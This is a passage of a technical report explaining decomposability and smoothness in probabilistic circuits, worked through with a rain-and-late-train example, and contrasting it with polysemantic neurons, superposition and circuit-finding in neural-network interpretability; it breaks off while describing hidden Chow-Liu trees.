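# Decomposability in probabilistic circuits and modularity in neural networks

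## What probabilistic circuits and neural networks are

A probabilistic circuit is a machine-learning model that computes how likely a combination of facts is, such as rain and a late train on the same morning. It is a graph of small arithmetic steps, with simple probability distributions at the bottom and weighted sums and products above them. A neural network is also a graph of small arithmetic steps, and most well-known AI systems, from image classifiers to chatbots, are neural networks. The relevant difference is how much of the inner structure the designer fixes in advance. Every product in a probabilistic circuit must combine parts that concern different variables, so the finished model comes with a division into parts. The designer of a neural network chooses an architecture and a training procedure, but any division of labour inside the network arises during training, and researchers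 have to look for it afterwards.

### Joint distributions and independence

Let X be 1 if it rains on a given morning and 0 if it stays dry, and let Y be 1 if the train is late and 0 if it is on time. A joint distribution gives a probability to every combination of values, here four, and the probabilities add up to 1. *Probabilistic Circuits*, by Choi, Vergari and Van den Broeck, gives a larger example in which a Los Angeles commuter's navigation software holds a joint distribution over the weather, the time of day and the presence of a traffic jam on each street. The commuter can ask for the probability of rain and a jam on Westwood Boulevard, or for the hour when a jam somewhere on the route is most likely. A full table for 30 yes-or-no variables has 2³⁰ entries, more than a billion, so any practical model has to represent the distribution more compactly.

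A marginal distribution covers only some of the variables. To get it, one adds up the joint probabilities over every value of the rest:

P(X=1) = P(X=1, Y=1) + P(X=1, Y=0)

*Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)* (Peharz, 2026) describes marginalization as ignoring or forgetting, because the marginal for rain is the same as if nobody had ever thought about the train. Observing rain instead calls for the conditional probability P(Y=1 | X=1), the chance of a late train given rain, which is P(X=1, Y=1) divided by P(X=1).

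Two variables are independent when observing one leaves the probabilities of the other unchanged. Equivalently, their joint distribution is a product, with P(x, y) = P(x)P(y) for every pair of values. They are conditionally independent given a third variable Z when the same equation holds with Z fixed: P(x, y | z) = P(x | z)P(y | z).

Independence and conditional independence do not imply each other. If autumn brings both more rain and more leaves on the track, and the leaves delay trains, then over the whole year a late train is more likely on a wet morning, because wet mornings are more often in autumn. But if rain has no effect on the trains within any one season, someone who already knows the season learns nothing more about delays from the rain. Peharz illustrates the reverse case with a doctoral student whose experiments give disappointing results. A flaw in the theory and a bug in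 the code are independent before the results are known, but after the bad results, finding a bug makes a flaw in the theory less likely.

### How a probabilistic circuit computes a probability

Several research groups independently developed this kind of model and gave it different names, such as arithmetic circuits and sum-product networks. Choi and colleagues proposed "probabilistic circuit" as the common name in 2020.

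The graph is directed, has no loops, and contains three kinds of node. An input node holds a simple distribution and returns the probability of the value it receives (or the probability density, for a continuous variable). A product node multiplies the outputs of its children, the nodes that feed into it. A sum node multiplies each child's output by a non-negative weight and adds the results. The value at the top node, the root, is the probability of the whole assignment. *Latent State Utilization in Probabilistic Circuits* (October 2026) uses the same definition, with each input node covering a single variable. Peharz also allows input nodes over several variables, such as a multivariate Gaussian, as long as their marginals are easy to compute.

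The scope of a node is the set of variables on which its value depends. An input node's scope is its own variable or variables, and the scope of a sum or product node is the union of its children's scopes. Decomposability requires the children of a product node to have disjoint scopes, and most of the interesting consequences come from it. Smoothness requires all children of a sum node to have the same scope. Without smoothness, a sum node could give weight 0.5 to a distribution over rain alone and 0.5 to a distribution over lateness alone. Its values for the four combinations of rain and lateness would add up to 2, so they could not be probabilities. Peharz nevertheless calls smoothness somewhat cosmetic, because a modeller can make any model smooth if it represents a distribution.

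A probabilistic circuit for the rain and the train needs seven nodes. The root is a sum node with weight 0.5 on each of two product nodes. The first product has two input nodes, with P(X=1) = 0.9 and P(Y=1) = 0.9. The second has two input nodes, with P(X=1) = 0.1 and P(Y=1) = 0.1. Both products have scope {X, Y}, so the sum node is smooth. Within each product, one child covers only X and the other covers only Y.

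To find the probability of rain and a late train, start at the bottom and work up. The first product is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and the second is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The root then gives

P(X=1, Y=1) = 0.5(0.81) + 0.5(0.01) = 0.41

The other three mornings go the same way.

| Morning | First product | Second product | Root |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, late train | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Rain, train on time | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
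| Dry, late train | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Dry, train on time | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.41 |

The last column adds up to 1, and the marginal probability of rain is 0.41 + 0.09 = 0.5. Each product column also adds up to 1. In general, if the input distributions are proper and the weights at every sum node add up to 1, then every node in a smooth and decomposable model is a proper distribution over its own scope. Peharz proves this by induction from the bottom of the graph, and adds that requiring such weights does not limit the model, since any other choice of weights has an equivalent of this form on the same graph.

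The model is therefore a mixture, and a larger model is a mixture of products of further mixtures. We can read the root as a random choice between bad mornings, when rain and delay are both likely, and good mornings, when both are unlikely. The graph contains only the numbers, and "bad" and "good" are labels added by the reader.

### Trained neural networks

Peharz defines a probabilistic circuit as "a type of neural network" that must obey particular constraints. On that view, this report compares a constrained network with an ordinary one. Below, "neural network" always means the ordinary kind.

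An ordinary network consists of layers of neurons. A neuron multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function, commonly the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. With the ReLU, a neuron with weights 2 and −1 and constant −0.5 has activation 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1 for the inputs 1 and 0.5. For the inputs 0 and 1, the total is −1.5, so the activation is 0. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) treats the activations of d neurons together as one point in a d-dimensional space, the activation space, and much of the theory is about the geometry of that space.

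A neuron's weights, unlike those of a sum node, can be negative, and the values inside a neural network don't need to be probabilities. The network also may not represent a joint distribution. For example, a classifier that predicts a label from a set of measurements estimates only the conditional distribution of the label. Peharz points out that the same network would be little use for predicting some of the measurements from the others.

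No one assigns roles to the neurons in a neural network, but some develop a clear one. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, studied the image classifier InceptionV1 and found neurons that respond to curved edges, each at its own orientation. The same network has a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues argue that it responds to these separately, rather than to a subtle visual trait they share, because images optimised to excite the neuron show whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts, but no blend of them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron in a language model that may fire for city names, date formats and fragments of program code.

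A neuron with several meanings is called polysemantic. Polysemantic neurons make a network much harder to understand, because one connection between two neurons with five meanings each combines 25 connections between meanings, which nobody can examine separately.

### Superposition

The main proposed explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons, so features have to share neurons. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "contains a curve" or "is written in French", and researchers usually model it as a direction in activation space. This definition is loose. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) settle for defining a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and admit that this is slightly circular.

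In InceptionV1, for example, one layer contains a clean car detector, which responds to windows above wheels. The next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues suggest that this saves neurons, and that it works as long as cars and dogs rarely appear in the same image.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, in which a layer stores two features in a single number. Each feature is 1 when present and 0 when absent, and the layer stores h = f₁ − f₂. A later step reads the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). This gives the right answer unless both features are present, in which case h is 0 and both are read as absent. If each feature independently appears in 1% of inputs, this error occurs once in 10,000 inputs, and the readout captures about 99% of each feature's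 variance. A readout without ReLU captures at most half, however rare the features are.

Networks can learn such arrangements in training, without anyone designing them. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to pass five features of unequal importance through two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, as the corners of a pentagon.

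The drawback is interference, because overlapping directions cannot always be told apart. Ivanitskiy and colleagues give an example in which red, green and blue are placed at equal angles in a plane, so that a dark red and a salmon pink fall on the same point. Limiting each colour to a mix of at most two of the three removes the ambiguity, but then salmon and white can't be represented.

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear what to generalise from their toy models to real networks. By 2026, Ivanitskiy and colleagues thought there was ample evidence of superposition in ordinary trained networks. A polysemantic neuron alone still does not prove superposition. Shi and colleagues take two features at right angles, one per neuron, and rotate the pair by 45 degrees. Each neuron now responds to both features because the feature directions no longer line up with the neurons.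 The directions are still at right angles, though, so reversing the rotation recovers both features completely.

### Mechanistic interpretability and the two meanings of "circuit"

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a trained network's behaviour by the internal computations that produce it. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) describes the goal as translating those computations into algorithms that a person can understand. One route is reverse engineering, which *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) breaks into three steps: split the network into simpler parts, form hypotheses about what each part does, and test them. The resulting algorithm can be surprising. A small network that learned modular addition (the arithmetic of a clock face) used Fourier transforms rather than adding and carrying as a person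 would.

The first step, dividing a network into parts, is already hard. Sharkey and colleagues conclude that networks do not naturally divide into the parts that engineers build, such as neurons and layers. Single neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features, and some representations seem to span several layers.

Researchers in this field also use the word "circuit", but for something different from a probabilistic circuit. Olah and colleagues mean a subgraph of a trained network, consisting of some features and the weights that connect them. In their example, a curve detector has positive weights from simpler curve detectors at matching orientations, laid out along the arc of the curve, and negative weights from those at opposing orientations. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka add that the subgraph should be the smallest one responsible for a given task.

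A probabilistic circuit is a complete model whose structure anyone can read from its definition. A neural circuit is part of a model, and experiments may refute the claim that a particular part is one. Below, both terms appear in full wherever a reader could confuse them. "Decomposability" also has two meanings. Elhage and colleagues use it for representations that split into features whose meanings do not depend on one another, but here it means only the rule that the children of a product node must have disjoint scopes.

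Decomposability guarantees that a probabilistic circuit is divided by variables from the start, whereas researchers have to search for a division into parts in a neural network. Sharkey and colleagues use "understanding" to mean knowledge of a network's mechanisms that lets a person predict its behaviour or reach some other practical goal. It is not obvious that dividing a circuit by variables makes it easier to understand in this sense.

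## The disjoint-variable rule at product nodes

Write sc(N) for the scope of a node N. A product node is decomposable if every two different children N and N′ satisfy

sc(N) ∩ sc(N′) = ∅

and a probabilistic circuit is decomposable if all its product nodes are. The definition does not mention weights or probabilities, so a program can check it from the graph and the scopes of the input nodes. The model of rain and trains is decomposable.

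The rule makes marginal probabilities fast to compute. Finding the marginal probability of one value of one variable from a full table over 30 yes-or-no variables requires adding 2²⁹ entries, about 537 million. Faster methods exist for particular models, but Leland (2025) notes in *On the Hardness of Approximating Distributions with Tractable Probabilistic Models* that the problem is #P-hard in general, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are easy to check. Nobody knows a fast method for that. In a smooth and decomposable probabilistic circuit, computing a marginal takes time linear in the size of the graph.

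### How a summation moves down the graph

Suppose we want to remove a variable Z by adding up the root's value over every z. Peharz shows that the summation can move down the graph one node at a time. At a sum node with children Nᵢ and weights wᵢ, where y stands for the values of the other variables,

Σ_z Σᵢ wᵢ Nᵢ(y, z) = Σᵢ wᵢ Σ_z Nᵢ(y, z)

This only changes the order of addition. The marginal of a mixture is therefore the same mixture of its components' marginals.

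At a product node, decomposability does the work. Only one child can have Z in its scope. Call it N, and let u and v be the values of the other variables in the scopes of N and N′. Then N′(v) is the same number for every z, and it can move outside the summation:

Σ_z N(u, z) N′(v) = N′(v) Σ_z N(u, z)

So the summation applies only to N, and N′ does not change. If we also want to remove a variable in the scope of N′, we sum over it within N′ in the same way. The order of removal does not affect the result, a property that *A Quantum Information Theoretic Approach to Tractable Probabilistic Models* (2025) calls any-order marginalization.

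The summation eventually reaches the input nodes for Z, each of which holds a probability distribution whose values add up to 1. We can therefore replace every input node for Z with 1 and evaluate the rest of the graph as usual. The same method works for integrals over continuous variables, since a density integrates to 1. If an input node covers several variables and we remove only some of them, we replace the node with its marginal over the rest. For a multivariate Gaussian, we do this by deleting the removed variables' entries from the mean vector and the covariance matrix.

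For example, replacing both input nodes for the train with 1 gives the probability of rain. The products become 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and the root gives 0.5(0.9) + 0.5(0.1) = 0.5. This matches the marginal found earlier from the full table.

With two variables this saves no computation, but the method's running time depends on the number of edges in the graph rather than the number of combinations of values. In *A Compositional Atlas of Tractable Circuit Operations*, Vergari, Choi and colleagues (2021) state that if the input nodes are easy to integrate, one pass gives the exact marginal for any subset of the variables in time proportional to the number of edges, whether it removes one variable or 500.

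Computing a conditional probability takes two passes through the circuit and a division. Peharz also gives a way to build a model of the conditional distribution on the same graph by changing the weights of the sum nodes. If we observe rain, we multiply each child's weight by the probability that the child gives to rain, then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1. The first product's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.5 × 0.9 / 0.5 = 0.9, and the second's falls to 0.1. The probability of a late train is now 0.9(0.9) + 0.1(0.1) = 0.82, which equals 0.41 / 0.5.

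### What goes wrong when children share a variable

Suppose a product node has two children, f and g, that both have scope {X}. Let f(1) = 0.9 and f(0) = 0.1, and let g(1) = 0.2 and g(0) = 0.8. The node computes f(x)g(x), which is 0.18 for x = 1 and 0.08 for x = 0, so the true total is 0.26. Setting both input nodes to 1 gives 1 × 1 = 1.

Multiplying out the two sums shows where the error comes from:

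(f(1) + f(0))(g(1) + g(0)) = 0.18 + 0.72 + 0.02 + 0.08

The terms 0.72 and 0.02 are f(1)g(0) and f(0)g(1). They combine rain in one child with dry weather in the other, even though the same morning can't be both. These terms appear because each child sums over X separately.

The node still gives the right answer whenever we specify X. In *On Relaxing Determinism in Arithmetic Circuits*, Choi and Darwiche (2017) make the general point that a graph of sums and products can compute a function correctly without computing its marginals. Their example multiplies a function of A, which is 1 when A = 1 and 2 when A = 0, by a function of A and B.

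| A | B | First function | Second function | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 12 |

For B = 1, the correct total over A is 3 + 10 = 13. A single pass gives (1 + 2)(3 + 5) = 24. The extra 11 comes from 1 × 5 and 2 × 3, which again use one value of A in the first function and the other value in the second.

Choi and Darwiche prove that this cannot happen if the graph is decomposable and smooth. The input nodes of their graphs are indicators. Each indicator corresponds to one value of one variable, and returns 1 if the variable has that value or has been summed out, and 0 otherwise. Choi and Darwiche select a part of the graph, which they call a complete subcircuit, by starting at the root, choosing one child of every sum node, and keeping all the children of every product node. Decomposability ensures that a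 complete subcircuit contains at most one indicator for each variable, and smoothness ensures that it contains at least one. So every complete subcircuit describes exactly one assignment of values to all the variables. Evaluating the graph with some variables summed out adds up the contributions of exactly the subcircuits that agree with the observed values, and this sum is the marginal.

A violation of smoothness makes the total too small. Consider a function that is 1 unless A = 1 and B = 0. We can write it as a sum of two children, one that checks for A = 1 and B = 1 and one that checks only for A = 0. When A = 0, the graph returns a total of 1, but the correct total is 2, one for each value of B. We can fix this by multiplying the second child by the sum of the two indicators for B. Choi and Darwiche point out that such repairs add only a polynomial amount to the size of the graph, whereas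 enforcing decomposability is computationally difficult.

### Repeated splits and the vtree

A product node divides its scope among its children, while each child of a smooth sum node has the same scope as the sum. Scopes therefore shrink at every product. A product over {A, B, C, D} might split them into {A, B} and {C, D}. Below it, a sum node might mix several distributions over {A, B}, each a product of a distribution over A and one over B. If every input node covers one variable, a path through a model of n variables passes through at most n − 1 product nodes. If each product halves its scope, a model of 1,024 variables needs ten levels of products.

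Decomposability applies to each product separately, so two products may split the same scope in different ways. Suppose the root is a sum node with two product children. One product splits the variables into {A, B} and {C, D}, and the other splits them into {A, C} and {B, D}. Each product has children with disjoint scopes, so the model is decomposable. But it has no single hierarchy of variables, because A is grouped with B under one product and with C under the other.

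Structured decomposability rules this out by requiring products with the same scope to split it the same way. Pipatsrisawat and Darwiche (2008) introduced the property for logical formulas in *New Compilation Languages Based on Structured Decomposability*, together with the vtree, which fixes the allowed splits. A vtree is a binary tree whose leaves correspond one-to-one with the variables. A product with two children respects the vtree if some node of the tree has all of one child's variables in its left subtree and all of the other's in its right. A model is structured-decomposable if all its products respect the same vtree.

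For the four-variable model, a vtree that fits the first product must separate {A, B} from {C, D} at its root. The second product needs a node with A and C together on one side, but this tree has none because its root puts A and C on opposite sides. A vtree that fits the second product cannot fit the first for the same reason. Pipatsrisawat and Darwiche used a formula with these two splits to show that some decomposable formulas respect no vtree.

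The same distribution may still have a structured form. Let the second product be f(A, C) g(B, D), with yes-or-no variables. We can replace it with a sum of four products, one for each pair of values a and b:

f(A, C) g(B, D) = Σₐ Σ_b [A = a][B = b] · f(a, C) g(b, D)

Here [A = a] is 1 if A equals a and 0 otherwise. Each of the four terms now has one factor over {A, B} and one over {C, D}, like the first product. This form needs four products instead of one, and the increase can be much larger for larger models.

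### Multiplying two models

Marginals need only ordinary decomposability. The stricter rule is useful when we want to multiply two probabilistic circuits and keep the result decomposable. For example, one circuit might represent a distribution, and the other a constraint that equals 1 for permitted assignments and 0 for forbidden ones. Multiplying them and rescaling gives the distribution conditional on the constraint. *Restructuring Tractable Probabilistic Circuits* (Zhang, Arenas and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the uses of multiplication, along with controlling the text a language model generates and computing a classifier's expected prediction.

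Suppose one model contains the product f₁(A, B) g₁(C, D) and the other contains f₂(A, B) g₂(C, D). Their product is

[f₁(A, B) f₂(A, B)] · [g₁(C, D) g₂(C, D)]

The two brackets have disjoint scopes, so the new product node is decomposable. This leaves a smaller multiplication inside each bracket, and we repeat the process down to single variables. At a pair of sum nodes, we multiply every child of one by every child of the other. An algorithm that stores its results handles each pair of nodes only once. Vergari and colleagues show that the total time is at most proportional to the product of the two models' sizes. For models with 1,000 and 2,000 edges, that is on the order of two million steps.

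If the second model instead contains f₂(A, C) g₂(B, D), the method fails at the first step. The four factors now cover {A, B}, {C, D}, {A, C} and {B, D}, and any division into two groups leaves some variable in both. Vergari and colleagues prove that multiplication is #P-hard when the two models' splits do not match, even if each model is structured-decomposable by itself. The two models therefore need the same vtree, or splits that can be rearranged to agree.

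Zhang and colleagues try to get around this by converting a structured-decomposable model to a different vtree before the multiplication. The conversion is always possible, but a naive version can produce an exponentially large model. For a class of models they call contiguous, they give algorithms that run in polynomial time or in quasi-polynomial time, which grows somewhat faster than any polynomial.

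In 2008, Pipatsrisawat and Darwiche similarly wanted to translate the parts of a large logical description separately and then join them with AND, as some methods for verifying hardware and software require. If two formulas share a vtree, joining them takes time proportional to the product of their sizes. No efficient algorithm exists for joining decomposable formulas in general unless P = NP.

### The rule's origin in logic

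The derivation of marginals above relies on the distributive law, a(b + c) = ab + ac, and very little that is specific to probability. The law also holds if we replace multiplication with AND and addition with OR, or if we keep multiplication and replace addition with taking the maximum. Wang, Van den Broeck and colleagues (2024) prove the corresponding result for all such pairs of operations in *A Compositional Atlas for Algebraic Circuits*, though the version with AND and OR came first.

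In *Compiling Knowledge into Decomposable Negation Normal Form* (1999), Darwiche proposed translating logical knowledge into formulas that contain only AND, OR, variables and their negations, and in which the inputs to an AND may not share variables. A program can then decide in linear time whether a formula is satisfiable, meaning that some assignment makes it true. An OR is satisfiable if at least one input is, and an AND is satisfiable if every input is, because inputs without common variables cannot conflict. Without the rule, this check would give the wrong answer for "x AND NOT x", whose inputs are each satisfiable alone but not together. Darwiche's other linear-time operation, forgetting a variable, is the logical counterpart of marginalization.

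Darwiche (2022) recalls in *Tractable Boolean and Arithmetic Circuits* that the original motivation was speed. Translating the knowledge takes a lot of computation, but it is done only once, and that work is spread over many later queries.

Darwiche next applied the idea to Bayesian networks, which define a joint distribution by giving the probability of each variable conditional on some of the others. He encoded the network as a weighted logical formula, translated the formula into a decomposable one, and replaced AND with multiplication and OR with addition to get an arithmetic circuit. *A Differential Approach to Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Darwiche, 2003) treats the distribution as a polynomial and gets answers from its partial derivatives. In the rain example with indicators as inputs, differentiating the root with respect to the rain indicator and then setting every indicator to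 1 gives 0.5(0.9) + 0.5(0.1) = 0.5, the marginal probability of rain. One pass up the graph and one pass down give all such derivatives.

These early arithmetic circuits also had to be deterministic, meaning that for any complete assignment at most one child of each sum node is non-zero. *Sum-Product Networks* (Poon and Domingos, 2011) dropped that requirement, which allows models like the rain model, where both products are non-zero every morning. Choi and Darwiche later proved that dropping determinism can make a model exponentially smaller while marginals can still be computed in time linear in the circuit's size. But it becomes harder to find the most likely assignment. The fast method replaces every sum with a maximum. In an example from Darwiche's 2022 article, this method returns 63, but the most likely assignment has value 78, the sum of 15 and 63 from two different subcircuits.

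Poon and Domingos were also concerned with computation. They asked under what general conditions the partition function is easy to compute, even though it has exponentially many terms. This function is the total that a model's raw scores are divided by to turn them into probabilities. They interpreted a sum node as a choice between values of a hidden variable, but they used this interpretation to derive a learning algorithm. Decomposability came from work on fast inference, and none of these papers justifies it as a way to make models easier for people to read.

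### The looser rule of consistency

Poon and Domingos required smoothness, which they called completeness, and, instead of decomposability, a weaker rule for products called consistency. For binary variables, a product is consistent if no variable appears negated under one child and unnegated under another. The product x · x, where x is the indicator for X = 1, is consistent but not decomposable. It causes no error because x is always 0 or 1, so x · x = x.

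The earlier product of f and g is inconsistent, since each child contains the indicators for both X = 1 and X = 0. Poon and Domingos prove that a smooth but inconsistent network can only overestimate a total, and the earlier product did so by giving 1 instead of 0.26. Vergari and colleagues describe smoothness and decomposability as necessary and sufficient for computing arbitrary marginals in one pass. The example of x · x shows that they are not necessary for every network with indicators as inputs. Their necessity makes sense as a condition on graphs whose input nodes may hold any function, because f(x)² generally differs from f(x).

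*On Theoretical Properties of Sum-Product Networks* (Peharz, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2015) proves that consistency does not allow much smaller models than decomposability does. If two children of a consistent product share a variable, only one value of that variable can appear beneath the product, and the product is zero for every other value. An algorithm can therefore remove the variable from the children and attach a single indicator for the permitted value directly to the product, with some extra bookkeeping for nodes that other parts of the graph also use.

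The resulting network is decomposable and represents the same distribution. It needs the same number of additions as the original, and the number of multiplications grows at most in proportion to the number of variables. If every sum and product in the original network has at most one parent, the decomposable network needs fewer multiplications.

Darwiche's method of derivatives fails for networks that are consistent but not decomposable, because they can contain terms such as x², whose derivative at x = 1 is 2 rather than 1. According to Peharz and colleagues, practitioners had used only decomposable networks, since decomposability is easier to ensure.

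## Independence within a context and independence overall

A product node that multiplies a distribution over {A, B} by a distribution over {C, D} treats the two pairs as independent, but they are usually not independent in the whole model. We therefore usually cannot read off from the products which variables are independent overall. Peharz points out that the distribution at the root does not show the independences of the products below it, because a mixture of factorised distributions usually does not factorise.

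In the rain model, for example, rain and lateness are independent within each of the two products but not at the root. There, rain and a late train each have probability 0.5, so independence would require a probability of 0.25 for both together, but the actual probability is 0.41.

### How a sum node restores dependence

Take a sum node with two product children, each over the same two yes-or-no variables. Let the weights be w and 1 − w. Let the products give rain the probabilities a₁ and a₂, and a late train the probabilities b₁ and b₂. Multiplying out gives

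P(X=1, Y=1) − P(X=1)P(Y=1) = w(1 − w)(a₁ − a₂)(b₁ − b₂)

In the rain model the right-hand side is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.16, which is the difference between 0.41 and 0.25. It is zero only if one product has zero weight or if both products give one of the variables the same distribution.

The left-hand side is the covariance of X and Y. Peharz gives the general rule that the covariance under a sum node is the average of the covariances under its children, plus the covariance of the children's means. If every child is a product that separates two variables, the average is zero for that pair, and all of their covariance comes from differences between the children's means. Peharz's extreme case is a mixture of Gaussians with diagonal covariance matrices. All the variables are independent within each component, yet such mixtures can approximate any density.

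Covariance can miss some kinds of dependence. Mutual information, the number of bits that one variable reveals about another, is zero exactly when the two are independent:

I(X; Y) = Σ P(x, y) log₂ [P(x, y) / (P(x)P(y))]

For the rain model this is 0.82 log₂(0.41/0.25) + 0.18 log₂(0.09/0.25), or about 0.32 bits. Late and punctual trains are equally likely, so the uncertainty about the train is one bit, and knowing the weather removes about a third of it. Within either product, the weather and the train are independent, so knowing the weather would not reduce the uncertainty about the train.

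A split holds overall when no sum node lies above it. In *Latent State Utilization in Probabilistic Circuits*, Shao and Liu score some images by dividing them into four quadrants and multiplying the four probabilities. This assumes that the left and right halves of a photograph are independent, which is convenient but false for most photographs.

### Contexts that a person can state

Suppose that a train's lateness depends on strikes, rain and leaves on the track. During a strike, the chance of a late train is the same whatever the weather or the state of the track. On other days, rain and leaves both matter. Lateness is then independent of rain in one context and dependent on it in another. Boutilier, Friedman and colleagues (1996), in *Context-Specific Independence in Bayesian Networks*, gave the formal definition. In its simplest form, X and Y are independent in the context c if

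P(x | y, c) = P(x | c)

for every x and every y that is possible in that context. Ordinary conditional independence requires the equation to hold for every value of the conditioning variable, whereas here one value is enough.

Three yes-or-no causes have eight combinations, so a full table for lateness needs eight entries. The strike rule merges four of them into one, which leaves five. Boutilier and colleagues write such tables as trees whose branching points each test one variable. Each path down the tree resembles a rule, which they argue makes it easy to get the probabilities from a human expert. A cause is irrelevant in a context if it appears on no path compatible with that context. This test never finds a false independence, but it can miss a real one that shows up only in the probability values.

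Probabilistic circuits can represent such cases directly, with a different child of a sum node for each context. *Sum-Product Graphical Models* (Desana and Schnörr, 2017) gives an example with a context variable Z. If Z = 0, the variables B, C and D are independent given A. If Z = 1, they form a chain, in which B depends on A, C on B, and D on C. The graph of a Bayesian network cannot show that these independences change with the value of Z, so it needs a single factor over all five variables. A sum-product network can give each case its own branch and share whatever the cases have in common. Desana and Schnörr add that the resulting graph is much harder to read than a graphical model, because it shows each operation of the computation.

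"There is a strike" and "Z = 0" are conditions that a person can state and check. Peharz, Gens and Domingos (2014), in *Learning Selective Sum-Product Networks*, show that determinism makes contexts observable like this. At most one child of each sum node is then non-zero for a complete observation, so the observation determines which child applies. One of their example networks works like a decision graph. The top sum node separates the first value of a three-valued variable X from the other two, a lower one tests Y, and a still lower one separates the remaining two values of X.

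The distribution of rain and late trains also has a deterministic form. Its root gives weight 0.5 to "it rains", where the train is late with probability 0.82, and weight 0.5 to "it is dry", where the train is late with probability 0.18. The four joint probabilities are unchanged. Determinism alone does not guarantee contexts this simple. In general, a context is the set of assignments for which a child can be non-zero, and that set may have no short description.

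### Contexts without a name

The original rain model is not deterministic, so the observed values do not always determine the context. Let Z be the root's random choice between bad and good mornings, with state 1 for the first product and state 2 for the second. A rainy morning with a late train came from the first product with probability 0.405 / 0.41, or about 99%. For a rainy morning with a punctual train, the probability is exactly 50%, the same as before any observation, so observing the rain and the train gives no information about the context.

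Poon and Domingos read every sum node this way. *Sum-Product Network Decompilation* (2019) describes the construction, in which each sum node gets a hidden variable with one state per child, and each child gets an indicator for its state. Setting one indicator to 1 and the others to 0 selects a single child. Setting them all to 1 sums out the hidden variable and gives back the original network.

Peharz, Gens and colleagues (2016), in *On the Latent Variable Interpretation in Sum-Product Networks*, found a gap in this construction. Suppose that only one of a sum node's two branches contains a certain lower sum node. When the other branch is selected, the network does not define probabilities for the lower node's states. Adding the indicators also breaks smoothness at the higher node. Peharz and colleagues add a sum node to the other branch to supply the missing probabilities. They prove that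 the enlarged network is smooth and decomposable and has the same distribution over the observed variables. However, the added node's weights can be any that add up to 1, so part of the hidden-variable model is arbitrary.

*Exchangeability-Aware Sum-Product Networks* (2021) uses the term "local independence" for what a product node represents, which is independence conditional on latent variables. "During a strike, rain does not matter" is the same kind of statement, but here the condition is a latent variable's value, such as Z = 1, and its only name is the label the reader gives it, "bad morning".

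### How much dependence the latent states can carry

The number of latent states limits how much dependence a sum node can restore. Suppose a sum node has h children, and each factorises over the same two blocks of variables, X and Y. Given the hidden choice Z, the blocks are independent. Shao and Liu derive

I(X; Y) ≤ I(X; Z) ≤ H(Z) ≤ log₂ h

The first step is the data-processing inequality. X carries information about Y only through Z, so it cannot reveal more about Y than about Z. The second step holds because no variable can reveal more about Z than the entropy of Z, H(Z) = −Σ P(z) log₂ P(z). This entropy is largest when all h states are equally likely, where it equals log₂ h.

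For the rain model, the four quantities are 0.32, 0.53, 1 and 1. Shao and Liu give an equation for the difference between H(Z) and I(X; Y), which is 0.68 bits here. Of this, 0.26 bits are the uncertainty about Z that remains after we observe both the weather and the train. The other 0.42 bits are, in total, what each variable adds about Z once we know the other. Both terms are zero if each block determines Z by itself. For example, changing every 0.9 to 1 and every 0.1 to 0 makes trains late exactly when it rains, and the mutual information rises to 1 bit.

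Doubling the number of states raises the limit by one bit, so 16 states can carry 4 bits and 2,048 can carry 11. Tensor networks, which build a large table of numbers by linking smaller ones, have a similar limit. *Plastic tensor networks for interpretable generative modeling* (2025) gives it as the logarithm of the bond dimension, the number of values the link between two parts can take.

The limit of log₂ h applies when a single hidden variable separates the two blocks. If separating them takes several hidden variables, their limits add up. *The Expressivity Boundary of Probabilistic Circuits* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies this with separation rank. A distribution's separation rank across a division is the smallest number of terms needed to write it as a sum of products, each a function of one block times a function of the other. Rank 1 means independence, and the rain model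 has rank 2. Zhao and colleagues prove that in structured-decomposable circuits, the logarithm of the rank can grow in proportion to the number of variables, but only for certain divisions that fit the vtree.

They tested how much the fit matters on two artificial datasets, one with dependencies between nearby tokens and one in which tokens copy distant ones. The circuits differed only in the order of the variables at the leaves of the vtree. The table gives the prediction loss per token, where lower is better. The last row is for a Transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models.

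| Model | Nearby dependencies | Distant dependencies |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit with nearby tokens paired | 3.16 | 6.30 |
| Circuit with distant tokens paired | 6.28 | 3.14 |
| Transformer | 3.02 | 3.02 |

The splits therefore matter even though the independence they impose does not hold overall. Sum nodes represent the dependence between variables, but the arrangement of the splits determines where in the circuit they can do so.

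### How much dependence trained models learn

Shao and Liu measured how much of this room trained models use. Their models were hidden Chow-Liu trees, a type of probabilistic circuit. To build one, they first link the observed variables in a tree that favours pairs with strong dependence. They then replace each variable in the tree with a hidden variable that has h states, and attach the observed variable to it, so observed variables can depend on each other only through hidden ones.

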